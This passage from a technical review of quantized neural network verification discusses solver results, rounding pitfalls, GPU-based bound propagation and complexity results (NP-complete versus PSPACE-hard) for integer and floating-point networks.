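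| Two of 256 | 90 / 2 / 8 | 41 / 8 / 51 | 6 / 22 / 72 | 1 / 50 / 49 |
| Two of 512 | 88 / 1 / 11 | 16 / 2 / 82 | 1 / 7 / 92 | 0 / 22 / 78 |
| Convolutional, 4 channels | 90 / 8 / 0 | 64 / 33 / 1 | 31 / 64 / 3 | 11 / 87 / 0 |

For the largest network, EQV solves most queries at ε = 4 and few at ε = 8 or 12. Extending its time limit from five minutes to 30 helped only slightly. Running the basic methods on 20 threads improved them by less than 10%.

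Huang and colleagues describe EQV as the first verifier to capture PyTorch's scheme precisely, but two details need checking. Their inequalities round ties upward, while PyTorch's rounding function rounds ties to the nearest even number. Their formula adds the bias after scaling the sum, which matches a deployed network only if the bias keeps its fractional part.

Gurobi computes in floating point and accepts small violations of constraints. With QVIP's power-of-two scales, the possible values of s/4 are a quarter apart, which is much larger than these violations. With arbitrary scales, a sum can lie very close to a rounding boundary, and the solver could place it on the wrong side, which could lead to a false proof.

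### Why real-valued verifiers go further

Huang and colleagues verified four networks in both real-valued and quantized form. The gap between the number of images they could prove safe and the number for which they found no attack was wider for the quantized versions. This suggests that quantized networks are harder to verify even at the same size, though the result also depends on the tools used for each form.

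A ReLU over the real numbers has two linear pieces. Once a verifier fixes which piece each neuron uses, the network is linear, and linear programming can settle that case in polynomial time. Fixing every clamp in an integer network doesn't make it linear, because rounding still makes neuron outputs change in steps. For the inputs considered earlier, interval analysis removes the small neuron's clamp, but the neuron's output still rises in steps from 2 to 6. An 8-bit neuron can have up to 256 steps. Henzinger and colleagues expected such steps to make methods based on linear programming extremely inefficient. QVIP's results show that this was too pessimistic for solvers that also handle integer variables.

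**Linear bounds are less precise.** They have to allow for each rounded value being off by half a step, and the next layer multiplies these errors by its weights. If the magnitudes of a neuron's weights add up to 10 and each input may be off by half a step, the sum may be off by five steps. Five steps are 8% of the range at 6 bits but only 0.5% at 10 bits, which may be another reason QVIP did better with longer words. It can't be the whole explanation, since the 4-bit network was often easier than the 6-bit one, perhaps because it has fewer steps to consider.

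QVIP's advantage on the same weights suggests that much of the bit-vector method's slowness comes from SAT solvers' trouble with long sums, because they search over bits and ignore the arithmetic. General-purpose solvers also do badly on real-valued networks. Giacobbe and colleagues cite work in which SMT solvers could not handle more than about 20 hidden neurons when the whole network was encoded as a single formula. Real-valued verification reached larger networks through algorithms designed for ReLUs, so part of the gap comes from specialization rather than quantization.

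GPUs speed up bound propagation because computing a layer's bounds takes matrix multiplications, which GPUs perform quickly. A verifier such as α,β-CROWN splits a query into cases, for example by fixing whether a ReLU is active, and computes bounds for many cases at once. A SAT solver's search is much harder to parallelize like this, since each step depends on earlier choices and learned clauses. The complete procedure of Lechner, Žikelić and colleagues for integer networks also runs on a GPU, so the advantage isn't limited to real arithmetic.

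### What complexity theory explains

Henzinger and colleagues offer a theoretical reason for the gap. They prove that verifying a quantized network is PSPACE-hard if the output condition is a formula in a bit-vector logic with equality and bitwise "and", "or" and "not", even with no condition on the inputs. Verifying a real-valued ReLU network with linear conditions is NP-complete. Most researchers believe PSPACE contains harder problems than NP, but nobody has proved it.

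The proof translates logical formulas with "for every" and "there is" into verification queries. One example is the statement "for every x there is a y that differs from x", where x and y are each 0 or 1. The translation represents each variable as a word with one bit for each value of x. The network outputs the constant word 01 for x, and a free input supplies the word for y. The first bit of y's word is the choice of y when x = 0, and the second bit is the choice when x = 1. The output condition requires the two words to differ in every position. The word 10 satisfies it, so the statement is true.

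Reversing the order gives "there is a y that differs from every x". Here y can't depend on x, so the network copies one bit of y into both positions, which leaves only 00 and 11. Neither differs from 01 in both positions, so the statement is false.

Each additional "for every" variable doubles the word length, so a statement with 20 such variables needs words of 2²⁰ (1,048,576) bits. The query stays short only because the word length is written in binary, which takes 21 digits.

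The argument no longer works if the word length is written in unary, so that the size of the problem includes every bit of every word. One can then guess an input, run the network on it and check the output in polynomial time, so searching for a counterexample is in NP. Bit-blasting also produces a formula of polynomial size. The networks in these experiments have short words, and devices usually add their products in 32-bit registers, which have room for only five "for every" variables.

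Alsmann and colleagues separate these cases:

| Network and arithmetic | Linear conditions | Bit-vector conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Exact rational numbers | NP-complete | – |
| Weights already quantized | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Rational weights, fixed-point word length given in binary | NP-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| The same for floating point with a constant exponent width | NP-complete | PSPACE-complete |
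| The same for general floating point | NP-complete | PSPACE-hard, in NEXPTIME |

NEXPTIME contains problems whose solutions may be exponentially long. Alsmann and colleagues attribute the rise from NP to PSPACE to the richer conditions, not to quantization. Their table supports a narrower claim, because when the weights are already quantized, bit-vector conditions alone leave the problem NP-complete. The rise appears only when the problem also includes the word length as a binary number.

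The proof that the fixed-point case needs at most polynomial memory uses an automaton that reads the network's inputs and outputs one bit at a time, starting with the lowest. The automaton has to store the carries, whose size depends on the weights and the number of inputs but not on the word length. Floating-point addition is harder to handle this way because it first shifts one number to align it with the other, and the automaton would have to store all the bits in between.

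The PSPACE-hardness part of these results comes from Henzinger and colleagues, whose proof shifts values by exponentially many places. The networks that Alsmann and colleagues define have no separate shifts, and a weight small enough to replace such a shift would take exponentially many digits to write down. PSPACE-hardness therefore seems to need its own proof for these networks. The NP result for binary word lengths also assumes that quantizing the weights takes polynomial time. This assumption fails even for the weight 1/3 if the format has exponentially many fractional bits and the procedure writes them all out.

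These doubts concern extremely long words and don't affect practical cases, where robustness queries use linear inequalities to compare outputs and the weights are already short integers. The problem is then NP-complete, as it is for real-valued ReLU networks, so the PSPACE theorem doesn't explain why bit-vector verification has fallen behind. NP-complete problems can still differ greatly in practice, and the measured speed-ups from interval analysis and integer programming show that much of the difficulty depends on the encoding and solving method.
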